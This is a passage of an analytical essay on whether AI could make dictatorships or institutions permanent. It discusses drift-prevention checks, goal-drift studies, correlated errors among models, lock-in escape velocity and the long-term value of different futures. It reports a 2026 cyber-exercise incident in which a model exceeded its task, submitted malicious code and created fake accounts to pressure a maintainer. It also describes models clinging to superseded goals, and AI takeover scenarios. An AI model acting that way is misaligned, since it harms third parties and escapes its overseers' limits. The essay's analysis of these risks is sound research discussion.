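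### The proposed checks

In the case of the million copies, the institution could wake several copies of the original AGI, which have had no chance to drift. Each would get a different briefing, with the arguments in a different order. Some could also advise on how to brief the others. If the copies all reached the same answer, the working systems would follow it. If they disagreed, the copies would discuss the case.

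For routine work, the institution could reset its AI systems to a tested state. A system that directs traffic, for example, could start afresh every morning because it doesn't need to remember last year. A system that designs new weapons needs long experience, so copies with much less exposure to the work could supervise it and approve each design before anyone used it.

If drift is random, a majority vote among many slightly different systems should cancel it out. The institution could also test its systems in simulated crises and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs of disloyalty.

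Some arguments might trouble even the original AGI. An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider them. It would choose a safe but less than ideal option, then train simple AI systems to recognise such arguments and keep them away from other AI systems. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophical and technological development so that no new dilemmas arose.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that human institutions have managed surprisingly well with staff who care about many things besides the institution. The Catholic Church has kept much of its doctrine for many centuries, even though it could not reset its priests to an earlier state. An institution whose staff were basically loyal from the start would find it easier to preserve its values.

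Some of these checks, such as resetting AI systems every day or putting them through thousands of simulated crises, could be seriously wrong if the systems can have interests. That might stop a decent government from using such checks, but a dictator could use them anyway.

### How the checks perform today

Researchers have tested simpler versions of the parts of such an institution, but not the institution itself. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a simulated hedge fund to run. The models had to maximise profit while under pressure from messages and news to favour low-emission companies. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gradually drifted from the profit goal. The newer ones showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

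The researchers then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and gave them its record. Several continued in the wrong direction, including two that had not drifted when they started from scratch. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across settings. Resetting a system may therefore achieve little if the fresh copy has to read what its predecessor did. The constitution's original AGI could have the same problem. To judge a case 300 years later, it would need to learn what had happened since, and the systems that brief it may have drifted.

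Menon and colleagues also changed the goal halfway through a run. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing the old one. Under a constitution that voters can amend, this behavior would be a failure too, because the AI would go on enforcing a law that people had repealed.

An AI could also lose rules it is meant to enforce. When an AI agent works on a long task, software often compresses its record to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes how this can silently delete safety rules, because a rule that hasn't come up yet looks irrelevant to the task. A constitution's limits on emergency powers could be lost this way, since they might go unused for a century before they matter a great deal. This seems easy to fix, since the institution could store the rules separately and reload them in full each day.

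Other evidence points to greater stability. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), AI models played people with assigned values who talked to one another repeatedly. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o changed their values, as did 6.4% of those played by the least stable model. These rates are low, but the simulations were short. If 1.9% of the remaining characters drifted in each run and nobody reset them, half would have drifted after about 36 runs. The study tested how well models kept to the values of a character they were playing, which may be easier or harder than keeping their own.

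Preventing drift might also make a system worse at learning. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found that a small network became worse at new tasks when researchers held its old internal representations in place. Those representations are not values, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests why rulers might find a completely stable AI less useful than one that can change.

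### Why a majority vote may not help much

Votes among AI systems face the same difficulty as stored copies, because they correct errors only if the voters make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. With k voters whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of effectively independent votes is

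k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The correlation was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even a million models with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

The same thing happens with law, which is closer to the constitution example. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) compared 15 models on questions about the Colombian legal system. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

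Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among those from the same developer. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that more varied groups of equally capable models gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On one, the rate fell from 4.6 to 3.2 per 100 questions.

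But the founders of a permanent institution would have a reason to avoid using several AI designs, because they would have to align each one separately and any of them might turn out to be disloyal.

The institution can survive a mistake that every copy shares. If the AI systems all misread the constitution in the same way, they may enforce that misreading for a million years. The founders would have failed to preserve their values, but their descendants would still be unable to change anything. Shared errors threaten the institution's survival only when they make it defenceless, for example if every copy is vulnerable to the same attack.

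### Death and changes of heart

Finnveden and colleagues examine what has ended governments in the past and ask what would remove each cause. One cause is the death of leaders, which AI might offer ways around. MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate him very closely. In this scenario, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

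AI copies of a ruler might not reliably enforce his values. Finnveden and colleagues note that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person can come into conflict. Stalin wanted to be in charge himself, and each copy of him might want the same for itself, so a government made up of these copies could be very dangerous for its members. A ruler would probably be safer with AI systems built to serve him than with copies of himself.

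A ruler could also live much longer in his own body if AI-driven research found a way to stop ageing. Sandberg's estimate suggests that this would not make an ordinary dictator secure, because most dictators lose power to their colleagues. A longer life would matter far more to a ruler who had already replaced those colleagues with machines.

Even if leaders continued to die, they might design their successors' preferences. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may also depend on new generations replacing old ones. If people design the next generation's preferences, that generation may inherit their views.

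An immortal ruler might still change his mind, as some leaders who could have kept power by force have done. MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to alter their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever shake it. A dictator who feared changing his mind could do the same.

### Outsiders

Foreign armies have ended many regimes. A power that dominated the whole world would face no foreign armies, and its officials would have no richer neighbours to envy.

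A ruler without such dominance might still be safe if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage for a time, but attackers eventually found ways round them. MacAskill suggests that the advantage could become permanent in space. If any group could defend a star system against any attacker, whoever settled it first might keep it indefinitely. On Earth, a lasting defensive advantage would protect a dictatorship from invasion, but its people could still see freer countries and might be inspired by them, although its AI guards would not necessarily be.

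Rival powers could also agree to freeze their relations. Two countries might build all their military machines to obey a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm that they would obey it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn that such commitments could remain in force even if both sides came to regret them. Governments today can abandon a bad treaty, and it has often been wise for them to do so.

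A dominant institution would also have to control the people it ruled. In principle, it could assign an AI system to watch each of them. According to Finnveden and colleagues, renting hardware with roughly as much computing power as a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, over six times what the world produces. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slow end of that range, the cost would drop to about $3 trillion a year after thirty years.

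Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such complete surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for parts of space that it doesn't control. It could otherwise leave them fairly free, and could even let them change the laws by voting if its founders wanted that.

Natural disasters are a smaller danger. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 90% chance of lasting 100,000 years but only a 37% chance of lasting a million. Machines should survive natural disasters better than people, because germs can't infect them and they don't need crops. If a large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption darkened the sky, they could run on nuclear power.

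The exception that Finnveden and colleagues take most seriously is the possibility of meeting an alien civilisation stronger than ours, though they expect any meeting with aliens to be billions of years away.

### New technology

New inventions have often changed who holds power and which values spread. Inventions would stop causing such changes at technological maturity, a hypothetical point at which people or their AI systems have made every major discovery. A regime that reached this point would never again face a weapon or a way of organising society that it had not already considered.

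A dominant institution might not have to wait that long. Farming spread partly because farmers could beat hunter-gatherers, but that kind of advantage matters only when the competitors are fairly equal. If one power already controls nearly all the world's AI systems and factories, a small group with a clever invention is unlikely to overtake it. The institution could also forbid research it disliked. But if it forbade too much, it might never learn to leave the Earth, which will become uninhabitable in about a billion years.

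This part of the argument seems weakest in the period just after AGI. MacAskill expects society to develop many new technologies within years or decades. Maturity can protect a young regime only if it survives this period, when it would face more surprises than governments have ever had to deal with and its own checks would still be new.

### How sure the argument's authors are

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but they are less certain that AI systems would remain faithful. They know of no credible objection that rules out total stability, though they can't show they have found every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

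They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years if it stayed on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they believe their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

To keep its values for a million years, an institution must make undetected drift extremely unlikely. If the chance of such drift is one in a million each year, the institution has only a 37% chance of lasting that long with its values intact. A 90% chance requires a yearly risk of about one in ten million. Its engineers could run ten million copies of the system for a year and see whether any failed, but this would not show how the copies would behave after 10,000 years of history.

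### What the failures of 2026 imply

Developers can't yet ensure that an AI system keeps to its instructions for a single task, let alone indefinitely. In a hacking exercise in July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

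In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model often concluded, for reasons that made no sense, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

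Simulated crises, one of the proposed checks, can't establish that a system is loyal if it behaves differently when it thinks the people involved are not real. But the model could often identify the right action even when it failed to take it, so a separate copy whose only job was to approve or block each action might have prevented some of the attacks. Finnveden and colleagues propose something similar, although the supervising copy would need accurate information about what the other copy was doing.

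The incident doesn't refute their argument, which is about what people could eventually build with a great deal of time and money. They also think that a dominant institution would face an easier alignment problem than AI companies do. It could manage with AI of roughly human ability. It could accept slow and wasteful methods, because it could forbid anyone else to use faster, less reliable systems. And its founders might accept an AI that only mostly shared their values, since the alternative would be to trust a long line of human successors. But a ruler who handed his army over to AI in 2026 would be taking an enormous risk.

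Finnveden and colleagues argue that even if unsolved alignment made permanent dictatorship impossible, the likely alternative would be rule by misaligned AI rather than politics as usual. Misaligned AI would also end human influence, so someone who fears losing that influence can take little comfort from the failure of alignment.

Their reply is convincing for AI that can take over. It applies less well to AI that is useful but sometimes unreliable, as today's systems are. A cautious dictator would keep human officers in charge of such machines, and those officers could still overthrow him. This arrangement might last for years or decades.

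Suppose a dictatorship is already established, and its AI systems gradually come to pursue goals the dictator never wanted. His values would have failed to last, but his subjects would be no closer to governing themselves, because the same systems would still control the weapons.

### Whether honest reflection would change the outcome

Some changes in values come from discovering that the old values were wrong, though this section has so far treated every change as a fault to prevent. Suppose two rival empires each preserve their founders' values, and both ask their AI systems to think honestly about whether those values are right. If there are moral truths that anyone can discover with enough thought, the empires might come to agree.

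Agreement might also come about through what is known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. According to this proposal, a big enough universe probably contains distant beings who reason much as we do. Our decision to take their values into account would be evidence that they were doing the same for ours. If the reasoning is sound, very different civilisations might all adopt a similar compromise.

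Finnveden and colleagues accept that their conclusion would be limited if all ambitious thinkers eventually reached much the same view. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could preserve an arbitrary set of values. They also acknowledge that most people might come to fairly similar ideas about what is good if they thought for long enough, and that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goal they could never change.

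Nobody knows whether reflection would lead to the same values from different starting points. Philosophers have disagreed about ethics for over two thousand years, but each had only a few decades to think, and many had to worry about what their rulers would allow. An AI system could think for much longer, although its conclusions might still depend on the values it started with.

A government would also find it difficult to stop reflection without harming itself. Some system has to understand an argument before anyone can know it is dangerous. Practical decisions also raise philosophical questions, such as whether the million digital copies are citizens, and a government that refuses to think about these questions may make disastrous mistakes. It could avoid many of them by halting technological progress, but it would then give up the wealth and security that new technology could bring.

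A dictator might accept that. He could alter his own mind so that he never doubted his values, and build his AI systems not to question them. Convergence would then affect rulers who are willing to find out that they are wrong, and the least thoughtful rulers would be the most likely to keep their values unchanged.

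## How control for a few decades could become permanent

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that leaders who can hold power for a decade could use that time to extend their rule and eventually make it permanent. Nobody can yet build an institution that would enforce its founders' values for a million years, but many governments manage to stay in office for another ten. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably keep power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, and the twenty to secure another forty. If they can go on like this without limit, they have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

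What the leaders control could grow too. At first they might want only to stay in office, and begin fixing particular laws later.

The point of no return may therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. If AI that can enforce a constitution forever is 25 years away, a ruler who takes power today and keeps it until then will decide what the AI enforces. MacAskill expects AGI within years or decades, and thinks it likely that someone could already reach escape velocity.

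### The arithmetic

Whether a ruler who keeps power for a few decades can keep it permanently depends on how the chance of losing it changes over time. For example, two rulers might each try to hold power for 10 years, then another 20, then another 40 and so on. The first has a 10% chance of failing in every period. The second also starts at 10%, but his chance of failing halves with each period, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on.

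The steady ruler's chance of getting through n periods is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so he eventually loses power. The improving ruler's chance of never losing it is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

| Periods | Years in power | Steady ruler | Improving ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 48% | 81% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
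| 20 | about 10 million | 12% | 81% |

After 30 years, the two kinds of ruler are almost impossible to tell apart. If we start by assuming a ruler is equally likely to be either kind, his surviving 30 years in power raises the probability that he is the improving kind only from 50% to 51%. We would have to watch several hundred such rulers to distinguish the two kinds by survival alone.

The steady ruler has roughly an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, even though he eventually loses power. His risk is the same in each period, but each period is twice as long as the last, so his yearly risk halves from one period to the next.

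The improving ruler's yearly risk of losing power has to fall by about three-quarters from each period to the next, from about 1% in the first to below 0.02% in the fourth, which begins in year 70. He is unusually secure even at the start, since 1% is about an eighth of the average dictator's yearly risk.

A ruler whose risk of losing power keeps falling may still be certain to lose it eventually. This would happen if his chance of failure were 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on (10% divided by the number of the period). He has a chance of ruling forever only if his chances of failure across all periods add up to a finite total. Any danger he can't reduce, however small, would also end his rule eventually.

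### Why rulers might try

MacAskill's essay and *AGI and Lock-in* give four reasons to expect rulers to start down this path:

1. People who gain great power will want to keep it.
2. They can invest in security in stages, without paying for permanence or knowing how to achieve it at the start.
3. AI will make their societies so rich that security is cheap.
4. Technology will change so fast that they will have to seek security early.

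These premises support the claim that somebody will try to make their control permanent. To conclude that the attempt will succeed, we must also assume that the risk of failure will keep falling fast enough, and there is much less historical evidence for that.

As evidence of the desire to keep power, MacAskill lists ideological purges. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 none were left in Europe. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people in two years.

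These cases are good evidence that people want to lock in their power or beliefs, but poor evidence that they succeed. Elizabeth I, who succeeded Mary in 1558, soon outlawed the Mass. Hitler murdered his rivals within the Nazi party in 1934, and his regime fell eleven years later. Pol Pot reportedly told his party to purify itself in 1978, and Vietnam drove him from power early the next year. The Cathars never came back, but three centuries after the crusade against them the Church began to lose much of Europe to Protestantism. In August 2025, MacAskill also listed Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus as countries whose leaders had recently entrenched and extended their power, but Hungary's voters have since removed their leader.

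AI could strengthen the motive if it helped extend human life. Self-interest alone would give a ruler who might live indefinitely a reason to secure the distant future, because he could still be in power then. In September 2025 an open microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants and living to 150.

Decent people may want to entrench themselves too. MacAskill points out that leaving the future open can look reckless to someone who fears that fascists might one day take over. Finnveden and colleagues add that people who don't know what they want for the future may still want to protect the conditions in which later generations can decide.

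Karnofsky writes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that most governments today are trying to improve people's lives rather than keep things as they are. He suspects this could change once technology leaves less to improve. In an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against locking in today's best guesses, which may contain errors we can't yet see. A government that agreed might restrain itself. But control can become permanent without anyone aiming for that, if the people in charge prefer to stay a little longer each time the choice comes up.

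### Security in stages

Rulers who move in stages can spread the cost and learn from experience how to build more stable AI. Finnveden and colleagues add that rulers can put off deciding what to preserve. They might first make society stable in general and become surer of their values over hundreds of years, so lock-in might not happen on any particular day.

The American founders are mixed evidence that control for a few decades could become permanent. They made the Constitution hard to amend, and their country grew powerful enough that their values might still be in place when AI can enforce them. But the Constitution also barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and that clause could not be amended until then. The importers were protected for about twenty years but failed to extend that protection, and Congress banned the imports from January 1, 1808.

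Another protected clause, still in force, prevents any amendment from taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. This rule gives small states the power to defend it, whereas the slave-trade clause let importers continue for a time but gave them no lasting power to protect their trade. A group can make its control permanent only if holding power in one period gives it control over what it will need to hold power in the next.

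### Money and speed

Suppose a society produces 100 units and its regime spends 30 of them on protecting itself, which leaves 70 for everything else. If output grows to 1,000 units and security spending triples to 90, 910 units are left, so people could be thirteen times richer. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this makes stability more attractive to anyone who values each additional gain in wealth less than the last.

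But a richer society is also more tempting to seize, and challengers would have more to spend. Wealth helps a ruler only if protection gets cheaper relative to attack. Pol Pot's Cambodia was very poor, so poverty doesn't stop rulers from seeking control. Finnveden and colleagues themselves think reaching agreement with other powerful actors is a much larger obstacle than cost.

Their argument about speed seems stronger. If AI made political and technological upheavals twenty times as frequent, a ruler who hopes to live another twenty years would face as many as people now see in 400. A regime that has a 1% chance of falling each year at today's pace would have only about a 2% chance of surviving them. To have a 90% chance, he would need defences that could protect a regime for 400 years at today's pace. He would still have those defences if change later slowed down, so a ruler who wanted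 only to die in office might end up with the means to found a much more durable regime.

The American founders also acted in a time of upheaval. They wrote the Constitution four years after Britain recognised their independence, when many of them feared the union would break up.

Rulers could have respectable reasons for building such defences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that better surveillance could catch bioterrorists and coup plotters as well as dissenters. Citizens might welcome it in a dangerous decade and find it hard to remove afterwards.

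But rapid change also makes the first period more dangerous for the ruler. If the improving ruler's chance of failure starts at 50% instead of 10% and still halves each period, his chance of ruling forever drops from 81% to 29%.

### Whether regimes get stronger with age

Robin Hanson doubts that lasting a long time makes anything more stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he notes that companies, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it still decays as programmers add features and adapt it to new hardware. Its parts become so entangled that every change gets harder, until someone replaces the whole program.

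Hanson applies the same idea to politics in *Will World Government Rot?* (2021). Legal systems also grow tangled, and empires rise and fall. A world government might decay faster than an ordinary state because it would have no competitors to keep it efficient. He cites evidence that a company's risk of dying doesn't depend on its age, but he later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they got older.

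The escape-velocity argument works only if a regime's yearly risk of ending keeps falling. A regime with a constant yearly risk like that of companies would end much sooner than the steady ruler in the table, and one with a rising risk would end sooner still. Sandberg found that the danger to dictators falls in their early years but then slowly rises again. All this evidence comes from institutions run by people. AI might remove that dependence on people, but a risk that falls forever would have no precedent among these institutions.

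In the book Hanson reviewed, MacAskill compares society to molten glass that may cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a blog post about the book, calls MacAskill's historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious. The Soviet Union and communist China don't fit it well, since both were most rigid under Stalin and Mao and loosened afterwards.

Veitch expects authoritarian states to become less secure over time, partly because AI will leave them with many redundant and disaffected citizens. But these citizens are a serious danger only while they have some way to hurt the regime, and automation might take that away.

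A regime could also survive decay. A world government could run everything badly for centuries if nobody could replace it. Caplan, quoted by Assadi, argues that stagnation could even help such a government, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten it.

### Whether competition continues

Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might allow lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published in November 2021, he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". That treatment rested on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

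On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson criticised Karnofsky's argument, saying that competition between societies would continue. Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most other sources of change, such as ageing, but he accepts that competition is different because governments run by digital people could still attack each other.

Karnofsky suggests three ways it might end anyway. A country that developed the right AI a few months before its rivals might gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. He says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about these possibilities.

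Karnofsky also notes that Hanson's alternative is quite predictable. If digital people multiply until they must work constantly to survive, the hardest-working and most aggressive of them will probably take over most of the galaxy. This future would have no permanent dictator, but nobody could choose a different way of life. Karnofsky contrasts it with "true dynamism", the open future that people might deliberately protect.

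Hanson sees a danger in such protection because a central power strong enough to limit competition could also impose its own values permanently. He thinks values would converge faster that way than through competition.

Assadi offers a way to estimate how likely competition is to decide the future. If competition wins whenever all three of the conditions that could prevent this are missing, the probability of such a future is at least

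P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives these 60%, 70% and 70% must accept a probability of at least 29%, leaving aside the chance that humans die out or AI seizes power first. The three numbers would have to be around 37% each to bring it below 5%. Assadi argues only that dismissing the possibility requires a set of very confident beliefs, and doesn't argue for any particular figures.

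A ruler who wants to stay in power forever needs one of the same three conditions, because otherwise rivals will eventually overtake his regime or force it to change. The figures above leave at most a 71% chance of a future in which anybody gets to choose, and that includes free futures as well as authoritarian ones.

Competition may still be too slow to stop a dictator in the first few decades. Countries keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage, because technology now changes too quickly for competition to eliminate them. Assadi gives the example of restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. A badly run dictatorship could survive for the same reason, and get far enough ahead in AI to have no serious competitors.

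### Heirs and allies

Some dangers to a regime come from within it and might not shrink. If a regime changes leader every 25 years, and each new leader has a 10% chance of dismantling it, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten successions, or 250 years. Better police would not reduce this risk, because they would obey the new leader.

A regime could choose its leader's successors more carefully, or find a way to keep the same leader alive. It could also build machines that enforce the old rules whatever a new leader wants. A reformer like Gorbachev might then take office and be unable to change anything. But if a future leader can't override the machines, the ruler who builds them might not be able to either, which gives that ruler a reason not to build them.

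Ruling groups can also split, just as the Allies became rivals within three years of defeating Hitler. If five allies rule the world and each has a 2% chance per decade of breaking away, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10% per decade.

Allies cannot easily prevent this by agreement. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, describes two states that agree one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by dividing what they are disputing in that proportion, but the stronger state could then use its larger share to demand more. Treaty-enforcing machines would help only if each side could trust their code. A 2015 programming contest showed how difficult that is. Contestants had to write innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear weapons that would secretly help one side cheat. The winner's program could pass off an object with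 very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

A split might not free anyone. One ally might defeat the others and rule alone, or each might keep its own territory behind strong defences. Even so, MacAskill told Wiblin that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. One reason to agree is that coalition members can object when one of them tries to entrench itself.

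### What an observer could watch for

To tell the steady ruler from the improving one, an observer has to look at what he is doing to lower his risk.

| What to watch | The hold on power is tightening if | It is not if |
|---|---|---|
| Special powers | Each extension is longer and harder to undo than the last | Temporary powers end on schedule |
| Succession | The leader removes term limits, or machines enforce his rules on his heirs | New leaders can change course |
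| Police and army | Machines take over jobs in which people could refuse orders | The ruler still needs soldiers' consent |
| Government data | Civilian records flow into police and military systems | Separate bodies can refuse to share them |
| Rivals | Other countries fall further behind in AI | They keep catching up |
| Plots and revolts | They fail at an earlier stage each time | They keep coming close |

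Pooled data may give the earliest warning. Sania and colleagues found that it is one of the features that enable authoritarian practices. These features don't depend on highly accurate or advanced AI, so an observer could see them long before AGI. Pooled data alone would be weak evidence, because governments also combine records for ordinary reasons.

Failed attempts to remove a ruler may be better evidence of how secure his control is than his survival. Whether a regime survives 30 years is a single outcome, but in that time it may face dozens of plots, strikes and refused orders, and an observer can compare how far each got. Simply counting them would be misleading, since plots also become rarer when a government is popular, and frightened people may hide their opposition until they see a chance to act.

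## What lock-in would mean for the value of the long-term future

A ruler whose hold on power kept getting stronger could govern for longer than the about 300,000 years that humans have existed. How bad that would be depends on how people lived under him and on what would have happened otherwise. One way to compare such futures is to estimate how good the world would be in each year and add up the estimates.

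### Adding up the future

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height at time t, written v(t), is how well things are going for humanity at that moment, according to whichever theory of value one prefers. The total value V is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

where τ is the number of years humanity has left and v̄ is the average value of those years. A typical species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasted another million and life never got any better than it is now, the whole future would be worth 10,000 times as much as the next century.

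In the table below, one unit is the value of one year of the world as it is today. The figures are invented, on the assumption that a free civilisation would last a million years and be, on average, ten times as good as today's world.

| Future | Units per year | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom throughout | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Dictatorship for 1,000 years, then freedom | 0.1, then 10 | 9,990,100 |
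| Permanent dictatorship that governs well | 5 | 5,000,000 |
| Permanent dictatorship, with lives barely worth living | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Extinction in 100 years | 1 | 100 |
| Permanent dictatorship, with lives worse than none | −1 | −1,000,000 |

A thousand years of dictatorship would reduce the total value of the long-term future by only 0.1%, although some 40 generations would live and die under it. If the dictatorship never ended, it would reduce that value by 99%.

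These sums give a year in the distant future the same weight as this year. Economists often discount later benefits. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a steady stream of benefits gets a third of its total value from the first 40 years and only about 0.005% from the years after year 1,000, so a permanent dictatorship would count as hardly any worse than one that lasted a thousand years. Ord rejects this kind of discounting. Experiments suggest that people are roughly indifferent to whether a benefit to somebody else comes sooner or later, and he sees strong moral reasons to treat people equally no matter when they live.

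The sums also leave out any part of morality that isn't about value. Ord mentions personal freedoms and unbreakable rules as possible examples. A benevolent dictatorship gets the same total as a democracy whose citizens are equally happy, unless our theory of value counts freedom itself. Someone who thinks it is wrong to rule people without their consent can object to the dictatorship whatever the totals are.

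### Why tyranny can count as an existential catastrophe

In *The precipice*, Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, because humanity loses its long-term potential if civilisation survives only in a form "with little or no value". In the table, extinction and a permanent dictatorship in which lives are barely tolerable each lose at least 99% of what a free civilisation would have achieved.

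Ord gives three reasons why existential catastrophes matter so much for the distant future. They could happen in our own time, they rule out any later recovery, and people can act to prevent them. A permanent tyranny would rule out recovery by definition, but whether one could arise in our time is a factual question.

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of the people in them want them:

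- Nobody wants an undesired dystopia. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All of them hate it, but nobody dares to stop first. If competition forced every country to hand control to machines, the result could be similar.
- Only some people want an enforced dystopia. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard example, and a world dictatorship over unwilling subjects would be another.
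- Most people want a desired dystopia. A population designed to love its dictator would live in one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a stranger case, in which people gradually hand everything over to machines that turn out not to be conscious. The society might look brilliant from outside, but there would be nobody in it whose welfare mattered.

Which worlds count as dystopias depends on one's moral theory. A world where everyone lived for ever as well as the luckiest people in rich countries do now sounds wonderful, but a utilitarian who thinks vastly more happiness was possible might call it an existential catastrophe, because most of humanity's potential would be lost.

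A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as empty or neutral. It could still be far better than today's world, and all the joy in it would be real. The term "existential catastrophe" can therefore cover both a torture state and a paradise that might have been bigger. The case against permanent tyranny is strongest where the tyranny would also be bad for the people living under it.

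### Whether anything except extinction has lasting effects

The "wash out" objection holds that people who care about the distant future can ignore most of this. It goes like this:

1. Over long enough periods, later events cancel the effects of almost anything people do now.
2. Extinction is an exception, because an extinct species doesn't come back.
3. People who want to benefit the distant future should therefore prevent extinction, and need not worry about who rules the survivors.

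William MacAskill's reply, in his Forethought essay on path-dependence, begins with the second premise. His rough guesses imply a chance of about 75% that another species or aliens would eventually replace us. If H is the value of a future with humans and R is the value of one with their replacements, the gain from preventing extinction is about

H − 0.75R

If the replacements would be as good as us, preventing extinction is worth 25% of what it first seemed. If they would be half as good, it is worth 62.5%, and if they would be one and a half times as good, its value is negative.

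Preventing an AI takeover calls for the same kind of comparison. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so someone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the distant future must think that civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but forbid one about whether the United States or China should dominate the world. He thinks human futures could differ enormously in value, even if any two of them are more alike than a human future and an AI one.

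MacAskill disputes the first premise, arguing that AI could make a political order last. He also thinks the division of space could begin soon, and that the first settlers might keep whatever they claimed. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be either wonderful or worthless, with a 50% chance of each. After a one-third fall in variance, an observer in 2100 could typically put the chance of the wonderful future at about 79% or 21%. Much would still be undecided, but this century would have changed the odds more than any century could if its effects faded.

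He expects most of the reduction to come from events other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model, and relies heavily on his belief that AGI will probably arrive this century.

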